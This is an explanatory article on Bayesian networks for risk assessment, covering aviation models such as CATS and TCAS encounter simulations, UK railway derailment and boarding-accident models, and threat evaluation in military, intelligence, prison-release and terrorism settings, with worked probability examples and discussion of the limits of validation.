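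They defend CATS by arguing that officials already rely mainly on expert opinion, which is just as uncertain, to decide which safety measures are worth the money. They also consider CATS more useful for comparing options than for estimating the risk itself. This is reasonable when the same error affects both options. If CATS puts the number of engine failures at twice the true figure, it may still rank two airports correctly, but it can't correctly rank two ways of reducing fatigue if the experts were wrong about how well they work.

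### Testing one piece against radar

Nobody could test the whole model, so Roelen looked for a part with an observable result. He chose the missed approach, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away, usually to try again. His network has six causes: visibility, crosswind, distance from the aircraft ahead, deviation from the correct speed, crew alertness and remaining fuel. Their distributions came from data, which included 27 million observations of visibility and 13,753 approaches by a large European airline, but the fuel data covered only 172 flights. The average rate of missed approaches and all six correlations came from one airline pilot, who answered seven questions.

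He compared the results with radar tracks of 207,478 approaches to Schiphol between November 2004 and October 2005, which included 277 missed approaches, or 1.3 per thousand. Both the radar data and the model showed more missed approaches when aircraft were closer together, and the rates were of the same order of magnitude. The model underestimated the rate when aircraft were very close together.

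This is the best evidence that the team's approach can work, since one pilot's answers came fairly close to a year of real traffic. But the test covers only one of the six causes, the one the pilot had judged by far the strongest, and does not show whether the effects of alertness or fuel are right. The error also occurs at the shortest distances, which probably matter most for safety.

Roelen argues that if a sample from each layer of a model passes such tests, the rest of that layer becomes more plausible, provided it uses the same assumptions and equally knowledgeable experts. This argument is hard to accept for the maintenance network, which relied on a single expert, or for the effects of management. He concludes that nobody should base a decision on such a model alone.

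He also checked a related model, built for the American aviation regulator, by comparing its rates of take-off and landing overruns with those in three earlier studies. The model gave 4.17 landing overruns per 10 million flights, while two of the studies gave 3.87 and 5.0. All of them used much the same accident records, so the comparison shows that splitting accidents into scenarios and adding them up again loses very little. It doesn't show that the model can predict anything new.

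### What users expected, and what the ministry planned

The intended users of CATS wanted different things from it. The ministry asked for a model that covered all commercial aviation in as much detail as possible, and its website suggested using the model to find the causes of individual incidents. Airlines had specific problems, such as a rise in overspeed warnings on one company's Boeing 777s, and were frustrated when they could not find them in the model. Roelen thinks no single model could be both so broad and so detailed at a reasonable cost. He also says the lack of a clear purpose made the model difficult to review. For example, when a pilot called part of CATS too simple, the developers couldn't tell whether the missing detail mattered.

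The final report compares CATS with 44 wishes from the ministry and marks most of them as fulfilled. Its response to the wish that the model might support communication with the public is "No, models do not do this". The report counts the wish for a "scientifically valid" model as met because the team had published papers, but adds that more validation is necessary.

The ministry planned to use CATS to help decide where its safety inspectors should concentrate. That required linking the nodes to the regulations that inspectors enforce, which the team had started but not finished. In *Advies betreffende het Causale Model van Luchtvaartveiligheid* (2008), the advisory committee DEGAS told the minister that CATS was state of the art and recommended starting with strategic questions. In January 2010 the minister sent parliament the final report and a response to this advice, in the Ministerie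 van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Veiligheidsbeleid Burgerluchtvaart* (2010). According to the final report, the start would probably be slow, since a similar model for chemical plants had taken about 20 years to enter Dutch law. The report describes intended uses and trial calculations, but no safety decision that the ministry had made with CATS.

Neil, who had worked on the City University safety networks, also built a Bayesian network of an air traffic control environment with Malcolm and Shaw. James Luxhøj of Rutgers University developed the Aviation System Risk Model for NASA. Its networks are based on accident case studies. Like CATS, it relies on experts to estimate the effects of untried changes, in this case how much a proposed technology would reduce the risk.

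### Learning encounters from radar

A collision over the German town of Überlingen in July 2002 shows what the second kind of network is for. A Boeing 757 and a Tupolev airliner were approaching each other at 10,800 metres. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend. As Roelen recounts, TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and all 71 people on board died.

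Engineers who want to improve a system like TCAS can't wait for such accidents, so they test it on simulated encounters. The simulations are useful only if the aircraft behave like real ones, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the American government, built encounter models by fitting Bayesian networks to radar data.

One network represents an aircraft's situation at the start of an encounter, including its altitude, speed, rate of climb and rate of turn. A dynamic Bayesian network represents how its movements change from moment to moment. A program chooses the arrows using a score that rewards a good fit to the data and penalises complexity. It fills in the tables by counting how often each combination of values occurs, so no expert has to estimate them.

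To create an encounter, a computer picks a random value for each node, parents first, using the probabilities in the tables. It does this for both aircraft and places them so that they pass close to each other. If a controller is handling at least one of the aircraft, their movements may be related, so the laboratory built a separate model for those encounters.

Engineers simulate each encounter twice, with and without the collision-avoidance system, and count how often the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose this happens in 2,000 of 100,000 encounters without the system and in 200 with it. The ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk in these encounters. The engineers can also look for encounters in which the aircraft come this close only because the system told a pilot to move. Lincoln Laboratory has used this method to assess TCAS and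 to develop its successor, ACAS X, for which a computer works out the best advice in advance.

The encounter models are easier to check because they represent ordinary flying. A radar that updates every four seconds, like the one at Schiphol, records 900 positions an hour for each aircraft. Researchers can leave some tracks out when they build the network, then see whether the simulated speeds and turns match those in the omitted tracks. Fatal accidents are too rare for this kind of check. At the average rate in CATS, the 207,478 flights that landed at Schiphol in Roelen's year of data would have about 0.12 fatal accidents, or one in nearly nine years. It would take decades to find out whether a safety measure had halved that rate.

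Lincoln Laboratory's networks also have a less demanding task than CATS. An encounter model only has to reproduce how aircraft already fly, while CATS needs causal arrows because it has to predict the effect of changes. Reproducing existing patterns is no longer enough when the traffic changes, for example when delivery drones are introduced, because radar tracks of airliners and private planes are a poor guide to how drones will move.

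Radar tracks of ordinary flights can't show how pilots will respond to TCAS instructions, so a simulation needs a separate assumption about this. If it assumed that every crew obeys TCAS, it would probably have counted the 2002 encounter over Überlingen as a success, although the two aircraft collided after one crew followed the controller's instruction instead.

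## How are they used to model railway accidents?

Britain's railways have relied on one national model of accident risk, the Safety Risk Model, for over two decades. RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, maintains it. The model covers 120 hazardous events, from train collisions to passengers falling at stations. It gives national averages, but many safety decisions concern one station or one stretch of track. Researchers proposed Bayesian networks for the railway mainly to estimate risk at individual locations like these.

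As Bearfield and Marsh explain in *Causal Modelling of Lower Consequence Rail Safety Incidents* (2010), the model multiplies the number of times each event occurs per year by the average harm it causes. Harm is measured in deaths, with ten major injuries or 1,000 of the slightest injuries counting as one death. About 1,000 incidents a year happen while passengers are getting on or off trains, and each counts on average as roughly 0.006 of a death. In 2009 RSSB put the total for these incidents at the equivalent of 6.35 deaths a year.

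National averages are useful for decisions that affect the whole railway. RSSB's *Safety Risk Model* (2022) gives the example of a proposal to modify train doors to make them less likely to trap and drag passengers. A cost-benefit analysis saved the industry up to £50 million in unnecessary spending. Averages are much less useful to a manager deciding whether to rebuild one platform. Bearfield (2009) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Using Bayesian networks to represent parameterised risk models for the UK railways*, that catastrophic accidents happen when several defences fail together. This is most likely where bad conditions coincide, such as worn equipment and fast trains. He calls these places "risk hotspots".

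### Turning an event tree into a network

Railway analysts traditionally use event trees to work out what may follow a hazardous event. *Generalising Event Trees Using Bayesian Networks* (Bearfield and Marsh, 2005) shows how to convert any event tree into a Bayesian network.

The smallest example has two events, the first with three possible outcomes and the second with two. Each path through the tree leads to one of two consequences.

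| First event | Second event | Probability of the path | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome 1 (0.1) | yes (0.01) | 0.001 | X |
| outcome 1 (0.1) | no (0.99) | 0.099 | Y |
| outcome 2 (0.2) | yes (0.7) | 0.14 | Y |
| outcome 2 (0.2) | no (0.3) | 0.06 | X |
| outcome 3 (0.7) | no branch | 0.7 | Y |

Two paths lead to X, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.061. The other three lead to Y, and their probabilities add up to 0.939.

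To convert a tree, the analyst makes a node for each event and one for the consequence. Arrows run from each event to every later event, because what happens first may affect what happens next. Arrows also run from every event to the consequence, whose table contains only zeros and ones and records where each path ends. The analyst can then remove two kinds of unnecessary arrow:

1. An arrow between two events can go if the probabilities of the later event are the same whatever happened in the earlier one, given the other events.
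2. An arrow from an event to the consequence can go if the other events already settle the consequence.

In the small tree, the arrow from the first event to the second is needed because the chance of "yes" is 0.01 after outcome 1 and 0.7 after outcome 2. If it were 0.1 in both cases, the arrow would be unnecessary. After outcome 3 the tree doesn't branch, because the consequence is Y either way. The analyst can enter any probability there without changing the result, so Bearfield and Marsh choose whichever value lets them remove the most arrows.

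The network gives exactly the same probabilities as the tree, so the conversion alone doesn't improve the estimate, but it makes the assumptions easier to see. An event tree shows clearly which combinations of events lead to which accident, but it doesn't show which events influence which. Bearfield and Marsh had met inexperienced users who didn't realise that the probability on a branch depends on the branches before it. They recommend using both diagrams.

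### The derailment model

Their main example comes from a 2001 study for a proposed upgrade to an urban railway. The analysts took the structure of the Safety Risk Model's derailment tree and adjusted it for local conditions, such as a 30 mph speed limit. For open track, the tree has seven events after the derailment. The first two are whether an extra containment rail holds the train and whether the train stays clear of other lines and the edge of the track area. The other five are which side it derails to, whether carriages fall over, whether it hits a structure beside the line, whether its body then collapses, and whether another passenger train hits it. The paths through the tree lead to 12 kinds of accident.

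After the conversion, the only arrow left between events ran from carriages falling over to hitting a structure. No arrow linked the direction of derailment to a second collision, even though another train can hit the derailed one only if it derailed towards the neighbouring line. The original tree branches for a second collision only on that side, so the rule for missing branches allowed Bearfield and Marsh to leave out the arrow. The omission does no harm when the network is used to predict accidents. But if an investigator entered that a second collision had happened, the network would not show that the train had derailed towards the neighbouring line. Anyone who wanted to reason backwards, as a doctor does from symptoms, would have to restore the missing arrows.

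They gained more by adding the conditions that make each event more or less likely. They asked the analyst who had drawn the original tree what he had considered when choosing its numbers. This gave them 12 conditions that were missing from the tree, including the curvature of the track, the type of train and the density of traffic. The table below gives the probability that a derailed train stays clear.

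| Speed of derailment | Straight track | Mild curve | Severe curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 15 mph | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Below 15 mph | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The pattern is plausible, because a train's momentum tends to carry it along straight track but off to the side on a curve. However, only the 0.29 comes from the original study, which assumed a severe curve and a speed above 15 mph. The other five numbers are the same analyst's own judgements. Even the 0.29 was partly a judgement, because the analysts had adapted it from the national model. The apparent benefit of straight track, an increase from 0.29 to 0.75, therefore depends on one person's opinion.

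Bearfield and Marsh used the network to compare the urban railway with a typical inter-city line. The less severe accidents were more likely on the inter-city line, mainly because its track was straight. However, the urban railway had a 30 mph limit, so its "above 15 mph" category covered only speeds between 15 and 30 mph. On an inter-city line, the same category includes expresses travelling several times as fast. Bearfield and Marsh warn that the speed ranges need to be reviewed before anyone draws real conclusions. They also could not determine how a train's weight affects its chance of falling over.

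### When the cause and the outcome share a condition

The derailment network begins after the train has left the rails, but some of the conditions in it also affect whether a train derails. This is another unsolved problem, and it could distort the estimate of total risk.

Suppose half of a line's traffic runs on straight track and half on severe curves. For derailments above 15 mph, the probability that the train stays clear is 75% on straight track and 29% on severe curves, so an analyst who simply averages the two gets 52%. But if derailments are nine times as likely on the curves, nine out of ten derailed trains will be on a curve, and the chance of staying clear is 0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.75, or about 34%. The chance of a derailed train straying from its own track is therefore about 66%, not the 48% implied by the simple average.

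Marsh and Bearfield later demonstrated a solution in *Why Risk Models Should Be Parameterised*, using a made-up example about falls on stairs. Old age and steep stairs make people more likely to fall, and also more likely to be badly hurt if they do. In the example, the building with steep stairs has mostly young users, so few old people use steep stairs. Using separate averages for falls and injuries overestimated some kinds of injury by up to 8%. A single network that covers both the fall and the injury avoids this error because it calculates the risk for each combination of age and steepness before adding the results. Averages can also underestimate risk, as in the derailment example above, so an analyst can't assume they are cautious.

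### Boarding accidents and the stations with no data

Boarding accidents, unlike derailments, are common nationally, but they are rare at any one station. About 1,000 happen each year across 2,518 stations, an average of 0.4 per station. Even if every station were equally dangerous, about two-thirds would have no incident in a given year, so a clean record is weak evidence that a station is safe. If a new measure halved the risk at an average station, there would be about ten incidents in the 25 years before the change and five in the 25 years after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

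British law requires railway companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which involves weighing safety benefits against costs. At the time, the industry valued preventing one death at £1.6 million. Eliminating the national risk of 6.35 deaths a year was therefore worth about £10 million a year, or £4,000 for an average station. Raising a platform on safety grounds would make sense only where the risk is far above average, so a manager needs to identify those stations.

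Bearfield and Marsh's 2010 model tries to work this out from the causes of accidents. It has three layers:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Circumstances of the journey | Station, season, rush hour or not |
| Causal factors | Weather, crowding, platform curvature, height of the step, passenger behaviour and others |
| Events | Fainting, slipping on the platform, slipping on the train, falling between the two, getting trapped in a door |

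The model uses incidents from the whole country to estimate how much each factor matters, then estimates each station's risk from its characteristics. A station with a high step and a curved platform can get a high estimate even if nobody has fallen there.

Suppose, as in their example, that passengers faint on 10 of every 10,000 boardings, or 0.1%. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 10% of journeys take place in hot weather but 40% of faints do, and that 20% of journeys are on crowded trains but 50% of faints are. Heat then makes fainting about four times as likely as average, and crowding makes it 2.5 times as likely. For a crowded train on a hot day, the model multiplies the two factors and gets ten times the average, or about 1%. In general,

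P(faint | weather, crowding) is proportional to P(weather | faint) × P(crowding | faint) × P(faint).

Repeating the calculation for journeys without a faint makes it possible to convert the result into a probability. This is the naive Bayes model that early medical programs used, with fainting in place of the disease. It assumes that weather and crowding are independent among passengers who faint, and also among those who don't.

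That assumption could easily be wrong, for example on a line to the seaside, where hot weather fills the trains. If heat and crowding were independent, the figures above would mean that 2% of journeys are both hot and crowded. If the true figure is 5%, and 20% of faints still happen on those journeys, the risk of fainting on them is four times the average instead of ten.

Pooling also assumes that a factor has the same effect everywhere. A high step may be more dangerous at a station used mostly by elderly passengers, but the model will not account for this unless it includes passengers' age. Because the method compares one factor at a time, it can also mix the effect of a hazard with that of a precaution. If stations with high steps tend to have more staff on the platform to help people, the steps will look safer than they are, and the model will underestimate the benefit of raising the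 platform.

As with the air safety model CATS, incident records alone can't show how much a factor matters, because they leave out journeys in which nothing goes wrong. In *Change and safety*, Bearfield, Holloway and Marsh (2013) therefore combined several sources of data into a separate model of how passengers normally use the railway, and compared it with the incident records.

The 2010 paper outlines a model. Bearfield and Marsh were still looking for data on each station's platforms and trains, and expected to ask experts where there were none. They were also experimenting with keyword searches of the written reports to speed up the manual work of classifying incidents by type of event. Marsh has also proposed a broader decision tool for the railway, and argues that the industry already has the data for it, scattered across several databases.

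### Signals passed at danger

A train that passes a red signal can collide with another train or derail. *Using Bayesian Networks to Model Accident Causation in the UK Railway Industry* (Marsh and Bearfield, 2004) uses a network to connect such incidents to their organisational causes, meaning how different parts of a railway company deal with each other. *Representing Parameterised Fault Trees Using Bayesian Networks* (Marsh and Bearfield, 2007) covers the more technical causes.

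The fault tree shows two ways a train can pass a red signal. In the first, the driver fails to brake, and so does the automatic protection system, which should stop a train that is going too fast. In the second, the driver brakes, but the train is moving quickly on slippery rails and its wheels slide.

The fault tree becomes awkward when an analyst extends it to derailments, because what happens after the signal depends on why the train passed it. A sliding train is already slowing down, so it will derail only if it reaches wrongly set points (the movable rails at a junction) close to the signal. A train that never braked can derail at points much further on, or on a curve if it is going fast enough. A standard fault tree also treats its basic events as independent, but sliding and failing to brake can't happen together.

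An analyst can still get the right answer from a fault tree by copying parts of it for each situation and adding a gate that prevents impossible combinations. Six events then appear in more than one place. One way to handle this is to calculate the result for each of the 2^6 = 64 combinations of those events, then take a weighted average. In a Bayesian network, each event appears once. The analyst adds a node for the situation, with three states (the train is sliding, the train never braked, or there is no danger of derailment), and draws arrows where one event affects another.

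Both methods give the same chance of derailment, but the network is shorter and easier to extend. However, a fault tree shows the AND and OR gates, while a network encodes them in tables that can be large. The derailment node in this example has four parents, whose states form 24 combinations, and a wrong number in one of the 24 columns is harder to notice than a wrong gate. More railway engineers also know how to read a fault tree, which matters when they check each other's work.

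### What the industry adopted

The industry did adopt the idea of estimating risk locally. In 2012, a review for ORR, the rail regulator, still described the Safety Risk Model as calculating risk for the whole system and then dividing it among routes and train companies. RSSB, where Bearfield had become safety risk assessment manager, then worked on estimates for particular places. In *GeoSRM*, Sadler, Griffin and colleagues (2016) describe a pilot for the Wessex region that divided 2,100 kilometres of track into sections of about ten metres and covered derailments, suicides, and slips, trips and falls.

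*Developing a new Safety Risk Model (SRM) methodology* (Gilchrist and Harrison, 2021) reports that RSSB next reviewed alternative methods for a new national model, apparently including Bayesian networks. Version 9 of the model came out in March 2023. According to RSSB's *Research in action*, it can analyse local risk from the characteristics of the track, equipment and services in an area, which is much of what Bearfield and Marsh had wanted. But neither this account nor the list of current tools in RSSB's *Safety Risk Analysis* mentions a Bayesian network. Although some of the tools may contain one, there is no sign that the derailment, boarding or signal-passing networks went into regular use.

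One of the tools on the list records how often trains approach a red light, which provides the information about safe journeys that incident records leave out. For derailments, RSSB has a model that estimates risk for every 25 metres of track. RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* (2026) reports that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, is using RSSB's risk model to decide where to fit guard rails, which guide a train that has already derailed. The work followed a recommendation from the investigation into the fatal derailment at Carmont in Scotland in 2020. The 2005 network also included the presence of a containment rail as one of its 12 conditions, but the industry is now addressing the same question with far more detailed information about the track.

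Haoyuan Zhang and Marsh developed a Bayesian network to help schedule railway maintenance, described in *Bayesian networks for critical maintenance decisions on the railway network* (2019). It combines inspection results with failure data from related equipment, pooling information across assets much as the boarding model does across stations. Dindar, Kaewunruen and colleagues used ten years of American accident reports to study derailments caused by extreme weather at points in *Bayesian Network-based probability analysis of train derailments* (2017). More recently, *Assessing the Influence of Drainage Condition on Railway Track Performance* links rainfall, soil, groundwater and the state of the drains to the shape of the track. This model should be easier to test than a derailment model, because engineers measure the shape of the track regularly and don't have to wait for an accident.

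Recent work also models attacks on railways. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) models a hypothetical attack on a system that controls trains by radio. The model's structure draws on the first author's experience with such systems and on published work about railway risk. In this scenario, two standard ways of scoring software weaknesses gave similar estimates of risk. Both estimates could still be wrong, and the researchers left comparison with other experts and published railway studies to future work.

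## Can they assess threats from people who adapt?

Unlike engines and rails, attackers choose when and where to strike, and they can change their plans when they see a new defence. Researchers have still built Bayesian networks for such threats. Some rate the risk to buildings, some judge whether an approaching aircraft or ship is hostile, and some help intelligence analysts decide between competing explanations. How far anyone can trust these networks depends largely on how much their answers rely on physical facts rather than guesses about other people's intentions.

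### Rating the risk to military bases

In 1996 a truck bomb at Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia killed 19 American airmen, and in 1998 bombs hit two American embassies in Africa. The US Department of Defense responded by licensing Site Profiler, a program that rates the risk of terrorist attack on each part of a military base. Its developers, Hudson, Ware and colleagues, finished it in August 2001 and describe it in *An Application of Bayesian Networks to Antiterrorism Risk Management for Military Planners*.

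Base planners already had a paper scoring method, DSHARPP, in which they gave each possible target 1 to 5 points on seven features, such as accessibility and population, and added up the points. A building that nobody could get near would score 1 for accessibility but could still total 31 out of 35 if it scored 5 on everything else. The military also sent out teams of eight to ten experts, but each team stayed for a week at most, considered only three to five targets, and might not agree with the next team.

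Site Profiler builds a 146-node network for each combination of an asset on a base and a threat to it, such as a barracks and a truck bomb. Some nodes describe how important the asset is to the base's mission, how desirable it is to an enemy and how easy it is to reach. Others describe how plausible the weapon and tactic are, and whether a terrorist group intends to attack. These nodes determine the likelihood of an attack, the asset's susceptibility to it and the consequences, and those three determine the risk.

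The developers first filled in the tables with "rough guess" values from the literature and conversations with experts. They then spent two days with each of three groups of experts, who specialised in threats, damage and accessibility. They asked how strongly one factor should influence another, rather than asking for probabilities, then entered suitable numbers and showed the experts the results. Most of the time went into agreeing on what the terms meant.

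To assess a particular base, a planner answers a questionnaire, and other programs supply facts such as the damage a bomb would do. The network gives less weight to the planner's opinions than to a reliable physical model.

The network ranked the risks from a small set of invented attacks in a sensible order. But Hudson and colleagues write that the experts' scenarios tended to be exceptional, such as an attack on the Pentagon, and that there was too little data for a definitive evaluation. They also didn't know whether two security experts using the program would rank the same threats in the same order.

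Estimates of damage are easier to check than estimates of likelihood. According to *Securing the Perimeter Virtually*, an article from the American military communications association AFCEA, an early assessment considered Khobar Towers safe with a ten-metre perimeter, well within range of a truck bomb. A blast model would have exposed that mistake. Engineers can test such a model with real explosives, but they have no similar way to test the probability that a group will choose one barracks over another.

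Site Profiler includes a simulated terrorist who searches a three-dimensional model of the base for a way in. The terrorist can find a weak point in the fence but doesn't consider attacking a different base. The program also solves a separate network for each pair of asset and threat, so strengthening one building doesn't raise the estimated likelihood of an attack on its neighbour.

### Is that aircraft hostile?

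A warship's crew may have only a minute or two to decide whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, sorts the evidence into proximity, capability and intent.

Proximity is mostly geometry. The crew work out when the aircraft will come closest to the ship on its present course, then add the time it would need to turn there and fly straight at them:

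time before hit = time to closest point + (distance from that point to the ship ÷ speed).

An aircraft flying at 300 metres a second that will pass three kilometres from the ship in 60 seconds could hit it in 70, since covering those three kilometres would take another 10 seconds. An aircraft's capability depends mostly on its type and weapons.

Intent is harder to judge. The clues include the aircraft's manoeuvres, whether its targeting radar is on and how it responds to an electronic request to identify itself. A hostile pilot can imitate an airliner's flight and leave the radar off until the last moment, and a harmless aircraft may fail to respond because its equipment is broken. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

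Hammond gives an example of a Bayesian network with three nodes. An aircraft has a 90% chance of being capable of an attack. If it is capable, it has a 70% chance of hostile intent, and if not, 20%. An aircraft that is both capable and hostile is certainly a threat, and aircraft with the other combinations are less likely to be. The overall probability of a threat is 66.1%.

Nobody has observed anything about the aircraft yet, so the 66.1% comes entirely from the assumed priors. A 70% prior for hostile intent would be far too high on a busy civilian route. If we lower it to one in a thousand, the probability of a threat is still about 9%, because the network's table gives a capable aircraft with no hostile intent a 10% chance of being a threat. That can't be the chance of an attack, so "threat" must mean something vaguer, which makes the figure as hard to check as a rating of "design quality".

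In *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, Johansson and Falkman (2008) built a larger network for air defence. They chose its inputs from a review of factors that earlier researchers had proposed, and designed it to cope with imperfect observations. They tested it on a synthetic scenario. Such a test can show whether the estimated threat rises and falls sensibly as an aircraft turns or speeds up, but the person who writes the scenario also decides which aircraft are hostile. Johansson's later thesis, *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems*, notes that armed forces already use many programs to rank threats and allocate weapons, but it isn't clear how to evaluate them.

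Hammond prefers a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, because a Bayesian network can't distinguish complete ignorance from a belief that all possibilities are equally likely. Suppose an officer is between 70% and 90% confident that an aircraft with its targeting radar on will fire. Dempster–Shafer theory can assign 0.7 to "will fire" and 0.1 to "won't fire", and leave the other 0.2 uncommitted.

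This could help the officer, since a large uncommitted share is a reason to look for more information. But the ship must eventually fire or hold fire, and Hammond's method ends by converting the result to ordinary probabilities. The usual conversion again treats ignorance as equal probabilities, splitting the uncommitted 0.2 equally, which gives an 80% chance that the aircraft will fire.

### Weighing explanations in intelligence analysis

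Intelligence analysts often have several explanations for the same evidence. To compare them, they can use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. They make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, mark where the two are inconsistent, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

Counting inconsistencies ignores how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than another. Suppose five independent pieces of evidence are consistent with two hypotheses but three times as likely under the first. The table shows no difference between the hypotheses, although together they multiply the odds in favour of the first by 3^5, or 243. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) therefore combined Heuer's method with Bayesian networks in *Structuring and Analyzing Competing Hypotheses with Bayesian Networks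 for Intelligence Analysis*. The hypotheses and the evidence become nodes, and analysts supply the probabilities.

A network can also allow for deception. For example, analysts might think there is a 10% chance that an enemy is planning an attack. An agent then sends two reports that an attack is coming. A genuine agent would send such a report 90% of the time if an attack were planned and 10% of the time if it weren't. If the analysts treat the two reports as independent, the probability of an attack rises to 90%.

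We can now add a node for whether the enemy controls the agent, give enemy control a probability of 20%, and assume that a controlled agent always reports an attack. The same two reports then raise the probability of an attack to only 31%. A third identical report would lower it slightly, to 30%, because a genuine agent would occasionally be wrong, so perfect agreement makes enemy control more likely. The improvement depends on someone having thought of this particular trick and estimated its probability.

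Most analysts aren't trained to build networks. Monash Lens' *Bayesian networks research helping intelligence analysts get it right* (2018) reports that people struggle with even a basic Bayesian network program without fairly extensive training. Researchers at Monash University and several British universities tried to solve this problem with BARD, a system funded by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. BARD guides small groups in building a network through the Delphi method, in which people share their reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Their paper *BARD* describes intelligence analysis as a new domain for Bayesian networks.

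The main test, *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020), compared 25 teams using BARD with 58 people working alone with ordinary office software, on three reasoning problems over five weeks. The teams did better on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. If the individuals' scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 92% of the individuals on the problem with the smallest gap.

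That is a very large effect, but the BARD users had teammates as well as networks, and groups often do better than individuals on problems like these. A comparison with teams who used ordinary software would have shown how much the networks contributed. The researchers also wrote the problems themselves so that they could score the answers. Real intelligence questions rarely come with enough information to calculate a correct probability, and an adversary may have planted some of that information.

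### Why almost every alarm is false

Buede, Mahoney and Tatman, in a homeland security handbook chapter also called *Bayesian Networks*, suggest using networks to identify and track suspects. This is difficult because attackers are extremely rare.

Suppose one person in 100,000 is a threat, and an indicator flags 99% of threats and 1% of everyone else. In a population of ten million, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats and 99,999 harmless people. A flagged person would therefore have about a 0.1% chance of being a threat, even though the indicator classifies 99% of both groups correctly.

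Arresting people because of this flag would make no sense. The flag can still help decide who gets a second check, as long as the check is cheap and does little harm to the thousand or so innocent people investigated for each real threat. The table shows what happens if investigators add equally good indicators and keep only the people flagged by all of them.

| Number of independent indicators | Threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
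|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 98 | 1,000 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 97 | 10 | 91% |

This improvement requires the indicators to be independent among harmless people as well as among threats. If one indicator is unusual travel and another is unusual foreign payments, an aid worker may trigger both for the same innocent reason. If half of the harmless people flagged by the first indicator are also flagged by the second, a person flagged by both has only a 0.2% chance of being a threat. A network can include the shared reason as a node so it doesn't count the same evidence twice.

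The starting group matters just as much. If investigators use the original indicator on a group in which one person in 100 is a threat, a flagged person has a 50% chance of being a threat. A careful tip-off that narrows the search can therefore help more than using a better indicator to screen everybody.

The 99% detection rate would also be hard to establish. If 20 known attackers had all shown the indicator, the true rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%. Unlike tumours, future attackers may learn what the authorities look for and change their behaviour to avoid detection. If the indicator then catches only 20% of them, it will still flag 99,999 harmless people but miss 80 of the 100 threats.

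### Violence after release from prison

Violence by released prisoners is much more common than terrorism, and researchers can follow prisoners after release to see whether they become violent. Constantinou and colleagues (2015) did this in *Risk Assessment and Risk Management of Violent Reoffending among Prisoners*. The team included Fenton and Marsh, who had worked on networks for software and railway safety. They worked with specialists in violence prevention to build a network linking risk factors, treatment and violence.

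They measured the network's accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.78 on cases held back from training, while established methods scored between 0.665 and 0.717.

This is better evidence than exists for any of the terrorism models, because the researchers compared the network's predictions with real outcomes. An AUC of 0.78 still means the network would rank the wrong person higher in 22% of such pairs. The AUC also measures only ranking, so a network could score well even if all its probabilities were twice as high as they should be.

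The network can also estimate how much a treatment would reduce the risk for a particular person, which the older methods couldn't do. But good predictions don't show that these estimates are right. Prisoners who accept treatment may be more motivated to change than those who refuse it, which would make the treatment look more effective than it is. Prisoners may also adapt, since someone who knows that clinicians ask about anger and drinking has a reason to give reassuring answers.

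Fairness is a further concern, because a mistake can keep someone in prison. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 prisoners, with 400 future violent offenders in the first and 200 in the second. A model catches 70% of the offenders in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group do go on to commit violent offences. In the first group it flags 400 people, including 120 of the 600 who would not have been violent (20%). In the second it flags 200, including 60 of the 800 who would not have been violent (7.5%). A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a prisoner who would not have been violent is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

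Better predictions would reduce both error rates, but as long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model can't equalise all these measures at once. The recorded rates may also be misleading. If the police watch one group more closely, more of its violence ends up in criminal records, and a model that learns from those records will overestimate the difference between the groups. Removing a node for ethnicity wouldn't solve this, because other nodes, such as neighbourhood or previous arrests, may carry much of the same information.

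### Attackers respond to defences

Past records are a poor guide to the risk of terrorism. In 2017 the Royal Statistical Society chose 69, the average number of Americans killed by lawnmowers each year, as its international statistic of the year, and compared it with two killed by immigrant jihadist terrorists. In *On lawnmowers and terrorists again*, Fenton and Neil (2018) object to judging risk from historical data alone. Lawnmower deaths vary little from year to year, but the average for terrorism depends heavily on which years are counted. Including the nearly 3,000 deaths on 11 September 2001 would add about 150 a year to a 20-year average. Terrorists, unlike lawnmowers, can also adapt when people take precautions.

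The US National Research Council made the most influential criticism in its 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The department had used a large event tree to estimate the risk from different biological agents. It had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use and what to attack, in the same way as to chance events. The review objected to this method and recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own goals. It also found mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support.

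The review's objection to event trees also applies to any Bayesian network in which the probability of an attack stays the same whatever the defender does. Bearfield and Marsh showed, in work on railways, that any event tree can be converted into a Bayesian network that gives exactly the same probabilities, so the conversion alone wouldn't answer the objection.

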